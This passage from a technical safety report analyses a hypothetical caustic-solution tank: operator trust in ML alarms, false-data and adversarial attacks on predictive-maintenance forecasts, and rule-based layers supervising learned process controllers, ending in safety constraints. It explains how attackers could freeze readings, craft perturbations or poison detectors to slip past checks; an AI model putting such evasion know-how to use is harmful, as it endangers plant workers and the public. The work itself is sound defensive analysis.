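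## Control-room operators and machine-learning alarms

Several of the tank's security constraints, such as the gauge comparison in SC-1, end with an alert to the operator. Whether the tank then overflows depends on the operator's process model, which includes beliefs about what the detector can detect and how often its alarms are real.

### Over-reliance and dismissal on the tank

Two loss scenarios show how such beliefs can lead to UCA-5, in which the operator leaves the inlet open while the level is above 1.3 m and rising [H-1].

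The over-reliance scenario starts with the replay and forged "open" command described earlier, against a detector that does not receive the gauge's reading. The SC-1 alert sounds after just under two minutes, but the detector raises no alarm. The operator knows that a dense batch of solution can cause this alert, takes the detector's lack of an alarm as independent evidence, and concludes that the gauge is reading high. But the detector has the same false reading as the display. The tank keeps filling, and only the float switch can stop it. Stuxnet's false displays misled the staff at Natanz in much the same way.

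In the dismissal scenario, the attacker freezes the reported level just below 1.0 m, and the detector raises an alarm after one minute. The operator has answered this alarm about once a shift for years and has never found anything wrong, so they acknowledge it without checking. An attacker could make the operator lose trust in the alarm sooner by causing false alarms beforehand.

An operator may also shelve an alarm, which means hiding it for a set time. Shelving is a command, so it needs its own entry:

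- UCA-42: The operator shelves the detector's alarm while the float switch is out for repair [H-1].

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the tank's detector still reads the level every 10 seconds but decides only every 30 seconds whether to raise an alarm. It then makes 2,880 decisions a day. If 0.1% of them are false alarms, operators receive about three false alarms a day, or one per eight-hour shift. If one real attack occurs in ten years and the detector catches it, operators will have answered one real alarm and about 10,500 false ones.

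For one alarm in ten to be real, the detector could raise only nine false alarms in ten years, which is less than one per million decisions. The owners could not confirm this rate before installation, because a million decisions take almost a year of normal running. The F1 score does not help much either. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which proposes a detector, reports that choosing a model by F1 may not give a plant the reliable detection and few false alarms it needs.

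The table shows the number of false alarms per real alarm, assuming the detector catches every real event. This ratio improves much faster if the detector also finds ordinary faults, such as a stuck sensor or a jammed valve.

| Real events | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 10,500 | 1,050 |
| One a year | 1,050 | 105 |
| One a month | 88 | 9 |
| One a week | 20 | 2 |

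A detector that reacts to both faults and attacks makes it harder for operators to choose a response, but operators trust it more because each fault it finds gives them a reason to answer the next alarm.

These figures count each false decision as a separate alarm. One disturbance can cause several false decisions in a row, so the operator would get fewer but longer alarm episodes, probably during startups and upsets, when the operator is busiest.

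### Alarm-management standards

Most work on plant alarms draws on ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Emerson, a control-system supplier, reports that both give 12 new alarms an hour, or 288 a day, as the most an operator can manage over the long term. According to ABB, another supplier, EEMUA 191 recommends fewer than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, or fewer than 144 a day.

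A detector that raises three false alarms a day uses up only 2% of the lower figure of 150. Fifty such detectors, one per tank or pump, would use up all of it. Many plants have no room for more alarms, since the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) estimates that meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms by an order of magnitude.

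A rate limit also does not show whether an alarm is worth answering. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) quotes the international standard IEC 62682, which defines an alarm as indicating a condition "requiring a timely response". An output that needs no response 10,499 times out of 10,500 hardly fits that definition. The current edition of the guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), covers alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms. The owners could therefore send the detector's output to a list that an engineer reviews each morning, but then nobody could count on it to stop an overflow that develops in ten minutes.

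Some plants count an alarm as a layer of protection. Digital Refining points out that the safety calculation must then include the chance that the operator fails to respond, and that some plants assume an unrealistic figure. Suppose an accidental fault would overfill the tank once in ten years, the operator fails to respond one time in ten, and the float switch fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows once in 10,000 years. If the operator dismisses nine alarms in ten, it overflows about once in 1,100 years. This calculation does not apply to an attacker, who may be able to disable the switch too.

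### Evidence from control rooms and from other fields

The evidence that control-room operators dismiss alarms comes mainly from accidents. HPOG, an oil and gas group that studies human performance, describes the explosions at an Australian gas plant in September 1998, which killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which arrived at 300 to 400 a day, only slightly above the 288 considered manageable under the standards. During one incident, operators received 8,500 alarms, or 12 a minute. IChemE gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, in which the operator can't keep up.

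*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, directs readers to the investigation of the 1994 Milford Haven refinery explosion, and EEMUA's guide summarises eight accidents in its appendix on poor alarm performance. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists the link between poor alarm performance and accidents as one reason for ISA-18.2. Because accidents have many causes, these cases do not show how many false alarms it takes before an operator stops checking them.

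Experiments have mostly measured how much correct advice helps. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. The team split them into four equal groups and gave each group one more aid than the last:

- an ordinary alarm list;
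- prioritised alarms;
- procedures on screen instead of on paper;
- an AI system that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover.

In two of the faults, both losses of tank pressure, the group with the AI system reacted and recovered significantly faster than the group with on-screen procedures. In the third, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating during an alarm flood while a field worker repaired its cooling. The AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not make significantly fewer errors. Prioritised alarms did reduce errors in the flood (p = 0.034), but the team made about thirty comparisons between those two groups, so one or two would pass the usual threshold by chance.

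The AI group also opened fewer procedures during the simplest fault. Amazu and colleagues attribute this to the system's shorter, more tailored guidance, but it could equally mean that participants checked the advice less.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used the same simulator with 47 participants, who worked with or without the AI's suggestions. The researchers treated the suggested control settings as optimal and scored participants on how closely they followed them. Someone who copied every suggestion without thinking would have scored perfectly, so this measure could not detect over-reliance, which can only be tested by including wrong advice.

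There is even less evidence on the loss of manual skill. CISA warns that reliance on AI erodes this skill and that staff may misinterpret AI outputs, but it gives no measurements to support either claim. The Ancona experiment compared novices with experienced operators, so it did not show how the same people's skill changed after automation took over their work.

Much of the experimental work on over-reliance comes from aviation, where researchers have given pilots wrong automated advice in simulators. Evidence on alarm fatigue also comes from computer security, where analysts complain of false alerts that lack context. These fields show what can go wrong, but their error rates may not carry over to the tank's operator, who has minutes to respond and can send someone to look at the liquid.

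### Whether explanations help

An explanation might make an alarm easier to check. *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a University of Bristol system that runs two detectors on data from the SWaT water testbed. After each alarm, software estimates how much each signal contributed to it, using up to four methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. Together the detectors flagged 40 of 41 attacks. The researchers recommend running both because each caught attacks that the other missed, but the operator would then receive false alarms from both. The article does not report how often the explanations named the right device, or any trial with operators.

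One test suggests that methods for explaining anomaly detectors' alarms often name the wrong signal. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) compared eight explanation methods on five detectors, using 156 manipulations from two water testbeds and a simulated chemical plant. The manipulated signal had the largest forecast error in 8% to 39% of detected cases, depending on the detector. It was missing from the top ten signals in at least 28% of detected cases.

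Timing was one reason. In one attack on SWaT, the detector raised its alarm more than 100 seconds after someone falsified a chemical sensor, and by then many other signals had moved in response. The specialised methods did better than a simple ranking by error only when their input began at the moment the attack started, which an operator would not know. They did worst on equipment with an on/off state, such as a tank's inlet valve. Combining methods worked better than using any single method.

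Fung and colleagues also asked seven practitioners, mostly security engineers, managers and consultants, to rate explanations from 1 (not at all useful) to 5. For lists of ten signals, the average rating was 1.6 if the manipulated signal was missing 40% of the time, 2.9 at 20% and 4.3 at 5%. The best combination of methods missed it roughly 20% of the time. Seven people are too few for precise figures, but the steep rise suggests that explanations are worth showing only if they are almost always right.

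*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) describes SHAP, LIME and a similar method as impractical for large water systems because they score signals one by one and neglect how sensors and actuators affect each other. It proposes modelling those interactions instead. Practitioners would probably welcome better attribution. In 18 interviews for *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025), people who protect industrial plants often reported struggling with tasks beyond detection, such as diagnosing alarms, and had little trust in vendors' technology. The researchers recommend pilot projects in which staff can try out a model.

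Even a perfect ranking cannot always identify the cause of an alarm. Suppose the tank's reported level stays constant while the inlet is open. An attacker may have frozen the reading, something may have half blocked the inlet, or the tank may be leaking 2 litres per second. All three produce the same readings, so no explanation computed from those readings can distinguish them, but a person who looks at the tank can.

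### Constraints on alarms, checks and drills

The analyst can now write constraints for the operator's part of the control structure:

- SC-10: The detector's alarm must state which reading disagrees with the forecast, by how much and since when, and must list the possible causes and the check that separates them.
- SC-11: The display must show when the detector last processed a reading, and must never show the absence of an alarm as "tank normal".
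- SC-12: After a detector alarm or gauge alert, someone must read the sight glass within three minutes and report the level without using the plant network. If the glass and the display differ by more than 5 centimetres, the operator must close the inlet with a hand valve.
- SC-13: Each operator must run the tank for an hour a month with the detector off, using the sight glass and the hand valve, while the float switch is in service.
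- SC-14: Once a month, at a time the operator does not know, a supervisor must trigger a test alarm and record whether someone reads the glass in time.

SC-12 would stop both scenarios. In the dismissal scenario, someone reads the glass four minutes into the attack at the latest, when the true level is 1.24 m and the display still shows less than 1.0 m. In the over-reliance scenario, someone reads it within five minutes, at about 1.29 m. If only a dense batch caused the gauge alert, the glass and the display show the same level and the operator can leave the inlet open.

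The check is itself hazardous because it sends a person towards a tank of caustic solution that may be about to overflow. The owners should therefore put the glass where someone can read it from beyond the reach of a spill.

The checks also take time, at most nine minutes a day for one detector with three false alarms a day. For fifty such detectors they would take up to seven and a half hours a day, so the owners can justify the check only where an overflow would do serious harm. At an unstaffed site nobody can reach the glass in three minutes, so the owners should not count the alarm as protection there.

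The monthly test alarms add 120 alarms over ten years, and a supervisor follows up each one, so the operator has a reason to answer alarms besides the one caused by a real attack. Operators may start to assume that every alarm is a test, but that does no harm as long as they still read the glass.

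## Falsified data in predictive maintenance

Maintenance planners work weeks ahead, whereas the operator at the tank has minutes to answer an alarm. *A Physics-Informed Benchmarking Framework for Machine Learning and Tree-Based Ensembles* distinguishes predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to forecast failures, from reactive maintenance, which waits for them, and preventive maintenance, which follows fixed service intervals. The forecast is usually of a machine's remaining useful life, the time left before it can no longer do its job. An attacker who falsifies the sensor readings can cause harm without sending the machine any commands, by leading people to repair it too late or take the wrong machine out of service.

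### A control loop that takes weeks

For illustration, suppose the tank's owners add a standby pump beside the duty pump, which does the normal work. A vendor's model estimates the remaining life of the bearings in both. Kundu, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *RobustPdM*, describe a common arrangement, in which a computer near the machine runs the model while a cloud service retrains it on new data and sends it back. The owners' control structure has these links:

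| Link | What it carries | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing to historian | Vibration and temperature | 10 minutes |
| Bearing to laboratory to historian | Results of a monthly oil sample | Up to 35 days |
| Historian to vendor's model to planner | Readings, then a forecast of remaining life | 1 day |
| Planner to supplier | Order for a new bearing | 30 days until delivery |
| Planner to crew | Work order | 2 days |
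| Crew to planner | Report on the old bearing's condition | Only after a replacement |

The crew's report is the weak link in the feedback loop because it can expose a false forecast only if the forecast leads to an inspection. If a false forecast makes a healthy bearing look worn, the crew opens the pump, finds nothing wrong and reports it, but if it makes a worn bearing look healthy, the planner sends nobody and the error goes unreported.

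The analysis needs two more hazards. H-4 is a pump running with a bearing worn past its limit, which can break the shaft seal and spray caustic solution [L-1, L-3, L-4]. H-5 is a plant with no pump fit to feed the process [L-4]. The new unsafe control actions are:

- UCA-43: The planner does not order a new bearing while the duty pump's bearing is failing [H-4].
- UCA-44: The planner orders work on a healthy standby pump while the duty pump's bearing is failing [H-5].
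- UCA-45: The planner orders the bearing when the old one has less life left than the supplier needs for delivery [H-4, H-5].
- UCA-46: The operator keeps the duty pump running after its bearing has passed the vibration limit [H-4].

The model's errors are causes of these entries, as with a detector that only informs. For example, an operator who feels the pump shaking may leave it running because the forecast still shows two months of life left.

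### Jet engines

Most experiments use C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated records of jet engines that run until they fail. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning enabled Predictive Analytics* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) altered the readings of 3 of the 21 sensors by 0.01% to 0.05%. The neural networks' errors grew 6 to 18 times, and their predictions of remaining life jumped to about 200 cycles when fewer than 100 remained. Some of these readings change by well under 1% over an engine's life, so a tiny alteration can be large compared with the changes caused by wear.

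False readings that lasted 20 cycles distorted the forecasts for more than 45 cycles, presumably because the networks use a long run of past readings. A technician who checked the sensor after the attack ended would find it accurate while the forecast was still wrong.

The alterations in that experiment were random, but Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, calculated theirs from the model, changing each reading by at most 0.3 on a normalised scale. One network's forecast of 125 hours rose to 176 or 250 hours, depending on the method. For another engine, a forecast of 132 hours fell to 97 or 78. The paper gives the rises as 14% and 20%, but the hours it reports amount to 41% and 100%. False readings calculated for one network also raised another's typical error from 5.8 to 24.1, so an attacker does not need the plant's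 own model.

Kundu and colleagues tested four types of neural network on falsified data, which made the forecasts up to 11 times worse. They reported that adversarial training, which adds falsified examples to the training data, made the models up to 54 times more robust.

Adversarial training looks weaker against an attacker who adapts to it. In *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), one fixed pattern of alterations lowered forecasts by 65 cycles on average. Under a simple rule for turning forecasts into maintenance orders, 70% of the records from healthy engines then triggered immediate maintenance. Adversarial training cut this to 4%, but an attacker who recalculated the alterations for the retrained model raised it to 49%.

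### A wind turbine and an air compressor

*Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a real 3-megawatt offshore turbine near Ireland. Its models forecast faults 30 minutes ahead, much shorter notice than a remaining-life model gives. The team raised the wind-speed readings by 40% to 80% in part of the test data, so a wind of 10 metres per second would read as 14 to 18.

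After the alteration, the share of faults a neural network caught fell from 94% to about 80%. XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, fell from almost 100% to no lower than 95%. Only 1.1% of the records were faults, and the team balanced the data with synthetic fault records, which may overstate both models' performance. An alteration this large should also be easy to spot by comparing the turbine with its neighbours.

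Arunkumar and colleagues include a real air compressor from the Porto metro, whose remaining life they forecast in days. Their check compares each new forecast with the machine's recent ones, using the physical rule that remaining life never rises and that it falls by at most one day per day, and sends suspicious forecasts to a person.

The team calculated that an attacker could hide an approaching compressor failure without triggering the check in 50% of the critical records when the only test was a fixed range, and in 18% with the physical rule. The rule's tolerance was 2.5 days, wider than the 2-day threshold for urgent maintenance, so it could not catch every such change. The data cover only two failures, so the percentages are rough.

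The team also used two sets of jet-engine records. In the simpler set, where the engines run under one operating condition, the rule prevented an attacker with a single attempt from hiding any failure. In the other set, which has six operating conditions, such an attacker could still hide a failure in about 10% of the critical records. Even in the simpler set, a patient attacker who altered every record hid 22% of the critical ones, the same share as with no check. The same attacker could cause needless maintenance in 64% of healthy records, because each accepted false forecast became part of the history used to judge the next. Comparing forecasts with the state at the last inspection lowered this to 48% when inspections took place every 25 cycles, but the figure was 66% when they took place every 50.

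The alterations could typically lower the model's forecast of remaining life by 67 cycles but raise it by only 9. The team had capped remaining life at 125 cycles in training, which probably left less room for the doubling that Mode and Hoque saw. Capping displayed forecasts would be an inexpensive protection for a plant too.

### What needless work costs

Arunkumar and colleagues price a missed failure at $50,000 and a needless repair at $200, so a planner who used their figures would accept up to 250 needless repairs to prevent one failure. That is reasonable when a noisy sensor causes the needless repairs. An attacker can exploit this caution to keep crews busy, or to time the repairs so that the standby pump is disassembled when the duty pump fails (UCA-44).

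Sending doubtful forecasts to a person doesn't remove this problem. When the attacker's only goal was to trigger the check, 96% of decisions went to a person.

Some sites have rules that turn a flood of false anomalies into a loss. *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical small reactor that powers a military base. If its monitoring system flags more than five anomalies in an hour, the operators must put the reactor into a low-power mode and call an inspection team. An attacker could therefore reduce the base's power with false anomalies alone. Frequent fault records would also bring more maintenance staff onto the site, giving an intruder more people to deceive.

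### A bearing that takes 30 days to arrive

In this hypothetical case, the duty pump's bearing has 40 days left on day 0. The planner orders a replacement when the forecast falls to 40 days, which allows 30 for delivery and 10 in reserve. An attacker lowers the vibration readings between the sensor and the historian so that every forecast is 40 days too long. Delays in the loop other than delivery are short enough to ignore.

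| Day | Forecast, true readings | Forecast, falsified readings | With true readings | With falsified readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 days | 80 days | Planner orders the bearing | Nobody acts |
| 20 | 20 days | 60 days | Bearing is on its way | Nobody acts |
| 30 | 10 days | 50 days | Bearing arrives and the crew fits it | Nobody acts |
| 40 | New bearing in use | 40 days | Pump runs normally | Old bearing fails as the planner orders |
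| 70 | New bearing in use | No longer applies | Pump runs normally | Bearing arrives |

On day 20, the planner's process model shows 60 days of remaining life when the true figure is 20. The forecast falls by one day per day, as a genuine one would, so the physical rule raises no alarm. The process depends on the standby pump for 30 days. If the attacker has also shortened the standby's forecast, a crew may have taken that pump apart.

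The result depends on when somebody notices the falsification. Before day 10, the planner can still order a bearing that arrives in time. On day 20, a new bearing would not arrive until day 50, but the operator can stop the duty pump before it breaks and run the standby until then. After day 40, the pump has broken and may have caused a spill.

### More time to check, less protection

A detector that watches for an overflow has to work within minutes. In the bearing case, the planner has weeks to send someone to the pump with a hand-held meter, which costs little. Maintenance is therefore the easier problem, provided the plant checks the pump in that time.

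Many plants don't treat these readings as a security matter. Control Global's *False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* (2024) argues that security programmes often leave out process sensors and that network monitoring relies on their readings being correct. At one large factory, more than half the sensors were broken or out of calibration, which reduced net productivity by about 3%. Staff used to that many bad sensors have little reason to suspect an attack when a sensor and a meter show different values.

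Condition data also travel further than a detector's readings usually do. In the jet-engine example of Mode, Calyam and Hoque, they go to the manufacturer, which issues the maintenance alerts. An analyst should include the manufacturer as a controller in the control structure, since one wrong model could mislead every customer at once. Attackers have months to work, so they can keep each false reading within a detector's tolerance or corrupt the records used for retraining. *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* considers a poisoning attack on a vibration detector that learns on the factory machine itself.

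### Constraints on pumps and forecasts

These constraints do not depend on the forecast being right:

- SC-15: A vibration switch with its own sensor must stop the duty pump and start the standby when vibration passes the limit.
- SC-16: Every 14 days, someone must measure each bearing with a hand-held vibration meter and record the result off the plant network. If the result shows wear, the planner must order a bearing whatever the forecast.
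- SC-17: The crew must replace each bearing at the manufacturer's service interval. A forecast may bring this work forward but may not postpone it.
- SC-18: The planner must not order work on the standby pump until a hand-held reading from the same day shows that the duty pump is healthy.
- SC-19: The owners must keep a spare bearing on site.

The interval between checks in SC-16 follows from the 30-day delivery time for a new bearing. Suppose a meter can show the wear 60 days before failure. Checking every 14 days reveals the wear at least 46 days before failure, so the new bearing arrives at least 16 days before the old one fails. With a check every 30 days, the new bearing might arrive on the day the old one fails.

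In the bearing case, SC-15 would save the pump, but the plant would still run on its standby pump for a month. SC-19 would avoid that month on standby, and for a cheap part it is probably the best of the five constraints. For a part too expensive to store, the owners would have to rely on the checks.

SC-17 reduces the savings that led the owners to buy the model. According to *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), airlines typically still service engines after a fixed number of hours or cycles set by the manufacturer, so they discard parts with useful life left. The owners could allow a postponement once a crew has opened the pump and inspected the bearing.

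Spirito and colleagues recommend one-way data links, at least three data-collecting computers from separate suppliers, and two people on every maintenance job. The second person would also make it harder for an insider to invent the hand-held reading.

The vibration switch can itself cause a false trip, which does little harm while the standby pump is ready to take over. But a false trip stops the process while a crew has the standby apart, so the planner should keep such jobs short and have the parts on site before the crew starts.

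## Learned process controllers supervised by rule-based safety layers

Unlike a predictive maintenance model, a learned process controller moves valves itself, so a false reading can disturb the process without any human action. The plants described here therefore supervise the controller with fixed rules. How well these rules protect against an attacker depends mainly on which sensors they use.

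### How a controller learns to run a tank

Engineers usually train a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator. At each step the controller receives observations, such as levels and flows, and sets something, such as a valve. It then gets a reward, which is a number. Training searches for the policy (the mapping from observations to commands) that earns the largest expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

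Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the tank's owners fit an inlet valve that can pass any flow from 0 to 4 litres per second, again with a spring that shuts it. They train a controller to set the flow every 10 seconds from its own last command, the reported level and the pump's state. Training penalises the controller one point for every centimetre between the level and 1.0 m at each reading, and w points for every change of 1 litre per second in the flow.

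If the level is 5 centimetres low and the inlet is passing 2 litres per second, the controller can recover in five readings by opening the inlet fully, or in ten by opening it to 3 litres per second. Ignoring γ, when w is 2 the penalty is 18 points for the fast recovery and 26.5 for the slow one, so the controller learns the fast recovery. When w is 10, the penalties are 50 and 42.5, so it learns the slow one.

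No engineer wrote down either behaviour. The reward also doesn't account for maintenance crews, so the controller isn't penalized for sending solution into an open pipe (H-3). If the simulator never produced a false reading, training doesn't show how the controller will respond to one.

### The layer, step by step

The owners can put a rule-based layer between the controller and the valve. At each reading, the layer does the following:

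1. It checks the level reading. If the reading is missing, older than 20 seconds or outside the tank's range, the layer goes to step 5.
2. It takes the flow that the learned controller proposes.
3. It clips the proposal to between 0 and 4 litres per second, and to within 0.5 of the current flow.
4. It vetoes the proposal and closes the inlet if the level exceeds 1.4 m or a maintenance permit is open on the inlet.
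5. If the check in step 1 fails or the operator presses "stop", it hands the valve back to the PLC's old open-or-shut rule.

Engineers should include the clip in the simulator, or the controller will learn to rely on jumps in flow that the real valve never makes. The clip must not slow the veto, because if the pump had stopped and the flow could fall by only 0.5 litres per second at each reading, the level would rise another 7 centimetres after passing 1.4 m, almost to the float switch.

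### Four years on a distillation column

A learned controller has run a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, for ENEOS Materials, which took over the business from JSR. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the controller's supplier, Yokogawa, reports that operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed to do both.

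The two companies trained the controller on a simulator of the column. They then compared its commands with live data and with past operating data, including periods when something went wrong. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller then ran the column by itself for 35 days and that all the product was fit to ship.

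A revised version of the controller started in April 2022, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, according to Yokogawa (2023). By 2026 it had run for more than four years, using about 40% less steam than manual control. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Rules limit what the controller can command, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (which block a command unless certain conditions hold) stay active. Operators can also switch it off and return to conventional control.

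In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators are now comfortable with it, which is good for production, but operators who have learned to accept strange valve movements may also accept one caused by a false reading.

Yokogawa has since gone from controlling one column to running several coordinated controllers on the unit that removes acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Early results showed that the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling learned control as a standard function of CENTUM, its plant control system (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026).

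Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news item, adds that the learned controller now operates inside the field control station, the device that runs the plant's ordinary control loops. An analyst should check whether the rules that limit the controller run in the same station, since an intruder there could reach both.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the supplier and its customers. They describe seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C and daily changes in feedstock, but no test with deliberately false readings, and they do not report how often the rules had to intervene. Four years of smooth running therefore shows that the controller copes with ordinary disturbances, but not how it would respond to an attack.

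### One false reading and two rules

Suppose an attacker freezes the tank's reported level at 0.95 m while the true level is 1.0 m. The learned controller outputs a higher flow, and the clip lets the flow rise to 4 litres per second. The safety layer's rule closes the inlet if the level exceeds 1.4 m, but it receives only the frozen 0.95 m reading, so it does not close the inlet. The table compares this rule with one that uses the pressure gauge at the foot of the tank. The comparison ignores the time the valve takes to move.

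| Time | Reported level | True level if the rule uses the reported level | True level if the rule uses the gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.95 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 5 minutes | 0.95 m | 1.3 m | 1.3 m |
| 6 minutes 40 seconds | 0.95 m | 1.4 m | 1.4 m; the rule closes the inlet |
| 8 minutes 20 seconds | 0.95 m | 1.5 m; the float switch acts | 1.3 m |
| 10 minutes | 0.95 m | 1.6 m if the float switch fails | 1.2 m |

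The rule based on the reported level is still useful when the reading is true and the controller has learned bad behavior. It does not protect against a false reading, however carefully engineers have checked its logic. An attacker can also use the rule to cut off the process's inflow, as with a detector that triggers a trip, because a false reading of 1.45 m would make the rule close the inlet.

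The rule can tolerate the gauge's sensitivity to density. If a batch is 5% lighter than normal, the gauge reads 1.4 m when the true level is 1.47 m, which is still below the float switch. If the batch is 5% denser, the rule acts at a true level of 1.33 m, which does no harm.

A software sensor could not replace the gauge, because a false reading in any of its inputs would also affect a rule that used its estimate. According to Le Fil IA, the software sensor in the new CENTUM version estimates a concentration or product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows.

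Even with the gauge, someone who can reprogram the PLC that runs the safety layer can delete the rule, so the float switch has its own valve.

### Bad handovers and repeated vetoes

The layer issues commands, so it needs its own entries:

- UCA-47: The layer does not close the inlet when the level is above 1.4 m and rising [H-1].
- UCA-48: The layer closes the inlet when the level is below 1.0 m and the process is drawing [H-2].
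- UCA-49: The layer hands the inlet to the PLC's old rule while a crew has the inlet pipe open [H-3].
- UCA-50: The layer ends a veto while the level is still close to 1.4 m [H-1].

UCA-49 is a handover from the learned controller to the old rule while a crew is at work, which happens if the learned controller's input fails. In the design above, the permit check applies only to the learned controller's proposals, so the old rule opens the inlet as soon as the level drops below 1.0 m, even if the crew is still working.

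A handover can also go wrong if the standby controller accumulates error while it waits. Many plants would fall back on a PID controller, which corrects for both present and accumulated error. Suppose a PID controller stands by on the tank for an hour while the learned controller keeps the level 1 centimetre below target. If the PID controller adds 0.01 litres per second for each centimetre at each reading, it has accumulated 3.6 litres per second by the end of the hour. When it takes over, it opens the inlet fully although the level is only 1 centimetre low. Engineers can avoid this by making the standby controller's output track the valve's actual position until it takes over.

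UCA-50 leads to repeated vetoes. Suppose the reported level is frozen at 0.95 m and the gauge rule releases the inlet as soon as the gauge is back at 1.4 m. The learned controller commands full flow again, the clip lets the flow rise gradually, and the level passes 1.4 m once more. Each cycle takes 90 seconds, so the inlet slams shut 40 times an hour. The tank does not overflow, but the valve wears out and each closure sends a surge to the equipment upstream. If the rule holds the inlet shut until the gauge reads 1.2 m, the closures fall to about seven an hour.

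An attacker might force the learned controller out of service. This would do little harm on the tank, because the old rule works well. At Yokkaichi, operators would have to go back to adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes after years of not doing so.

These constraints follow:

- SC-20: The rule that closes the inlet at 1.4 m must use the pressure gauge, on a wire separate from the level sensor's.
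- SC-21: After a veto, the inlet must stay shut until the gauge reads 1.2 m. It must then pass a fixed 2 litres per second until the operator has compared the sight glass with the display.
- SC-22: The permit check must apply to every controller that can open the inlet.
- SC-23: After three vetoes in a day, the learned controller must stay off until an engineer has found the cause.

SC-21 keeps the old rule from controlling the valve, because that rule would act on the same false reading and reopen the inlet. The fixed flow is the same bounded action suggested earlier for the detector. If the pump stops, the gauge rule closes the inlet again at 1.4 m.

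### RL-STPA on a simulated drone

The safety layer's rules cover only the unsafe commands the analyst has thought of. *RL-STPA* looks for other unsafe commands by running the trained controller. It starts from the premise that a learned policy maps observations directly to actions, so the analyst cannot break down its decisions as with ordinary logic.

| Step | In STPA | In RL-STPA |
|---|---|---|
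| 1 | Define losses and hazards | Unchanged |
| 2 | Draw the control structure | Divide the task into subtasks, mainly by phase |
| 3 | Put each command through the four types | Put the policy's behaviour in each subtask through the four types |
| 4 | Reason out the loss scenarios | Run the policy many times with disturbances and study the failures |
| Afterwards | Write constraints | Set operating limits, change the reward and training, then repeat |

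The case study is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. After 20 million training steps, the team tested one subtask, flying around an obstacle, 20 times in each condition. All 20 flights around a single tree in still air succeeded, but the drone broke its minimum separation of 0.25 m, which the success rate does not measure. Around a cluster of three trees, 90% of flights succeeded.

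Wind hurt performance more, with a success rate of 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The team traced most failures to avoidance that was too weak or too strong, and concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion is generous, since one flight in 20 failed at that speed. Twenty successes out of 20 are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The team then added training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but has not yet published the results.

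The most useful idea for an owner is to test each phase of operation separately. On the tank, the phases might be the first fill, steady running, the change from one pump to the other, and draining. A controller could do poorly during the changeover and still do well on average, because the changeover takes up a tiny part of the year.

One weakness of the method for security is that its disturbances are noise, delay, blocked sensors and wind, none of them chosen by an attacker. On the tank, random noise of 1 centimetre in the level reading largely averages out, whereas the attacker's slow drift adds up. An analyst could easily add frozen, drifting and replayed readings to the list of disturbances.

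The second weakness is harder to fix within the method. Subtasks replace the control structure, so no arrows show where the observations come from. A tank analysis done this way would miss that the controller and the 1.4 m rule share a sensor. An analyst concerned with attacks should also draw the control structure and use the subtasks to organise the tests.

### Digital twins for a reactor

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology did include an attacker when they assessed a control system built from digital twins (Spirito and Lamb, 2023, *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*). Digital twins here are learned models that mirror a plant or one of its components. The testbed connects a simulated pressurised water reactor to a real PLC. One model monitors 70 plant variables for malfunctions. Two others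 cover a steam generator, which uses the reactor's heat to boil water. One of these classifies the generator's state as steady or changing, and the other forecasts its flows. The team built each model twice, once with manual tuning and once with automatic tuning software.

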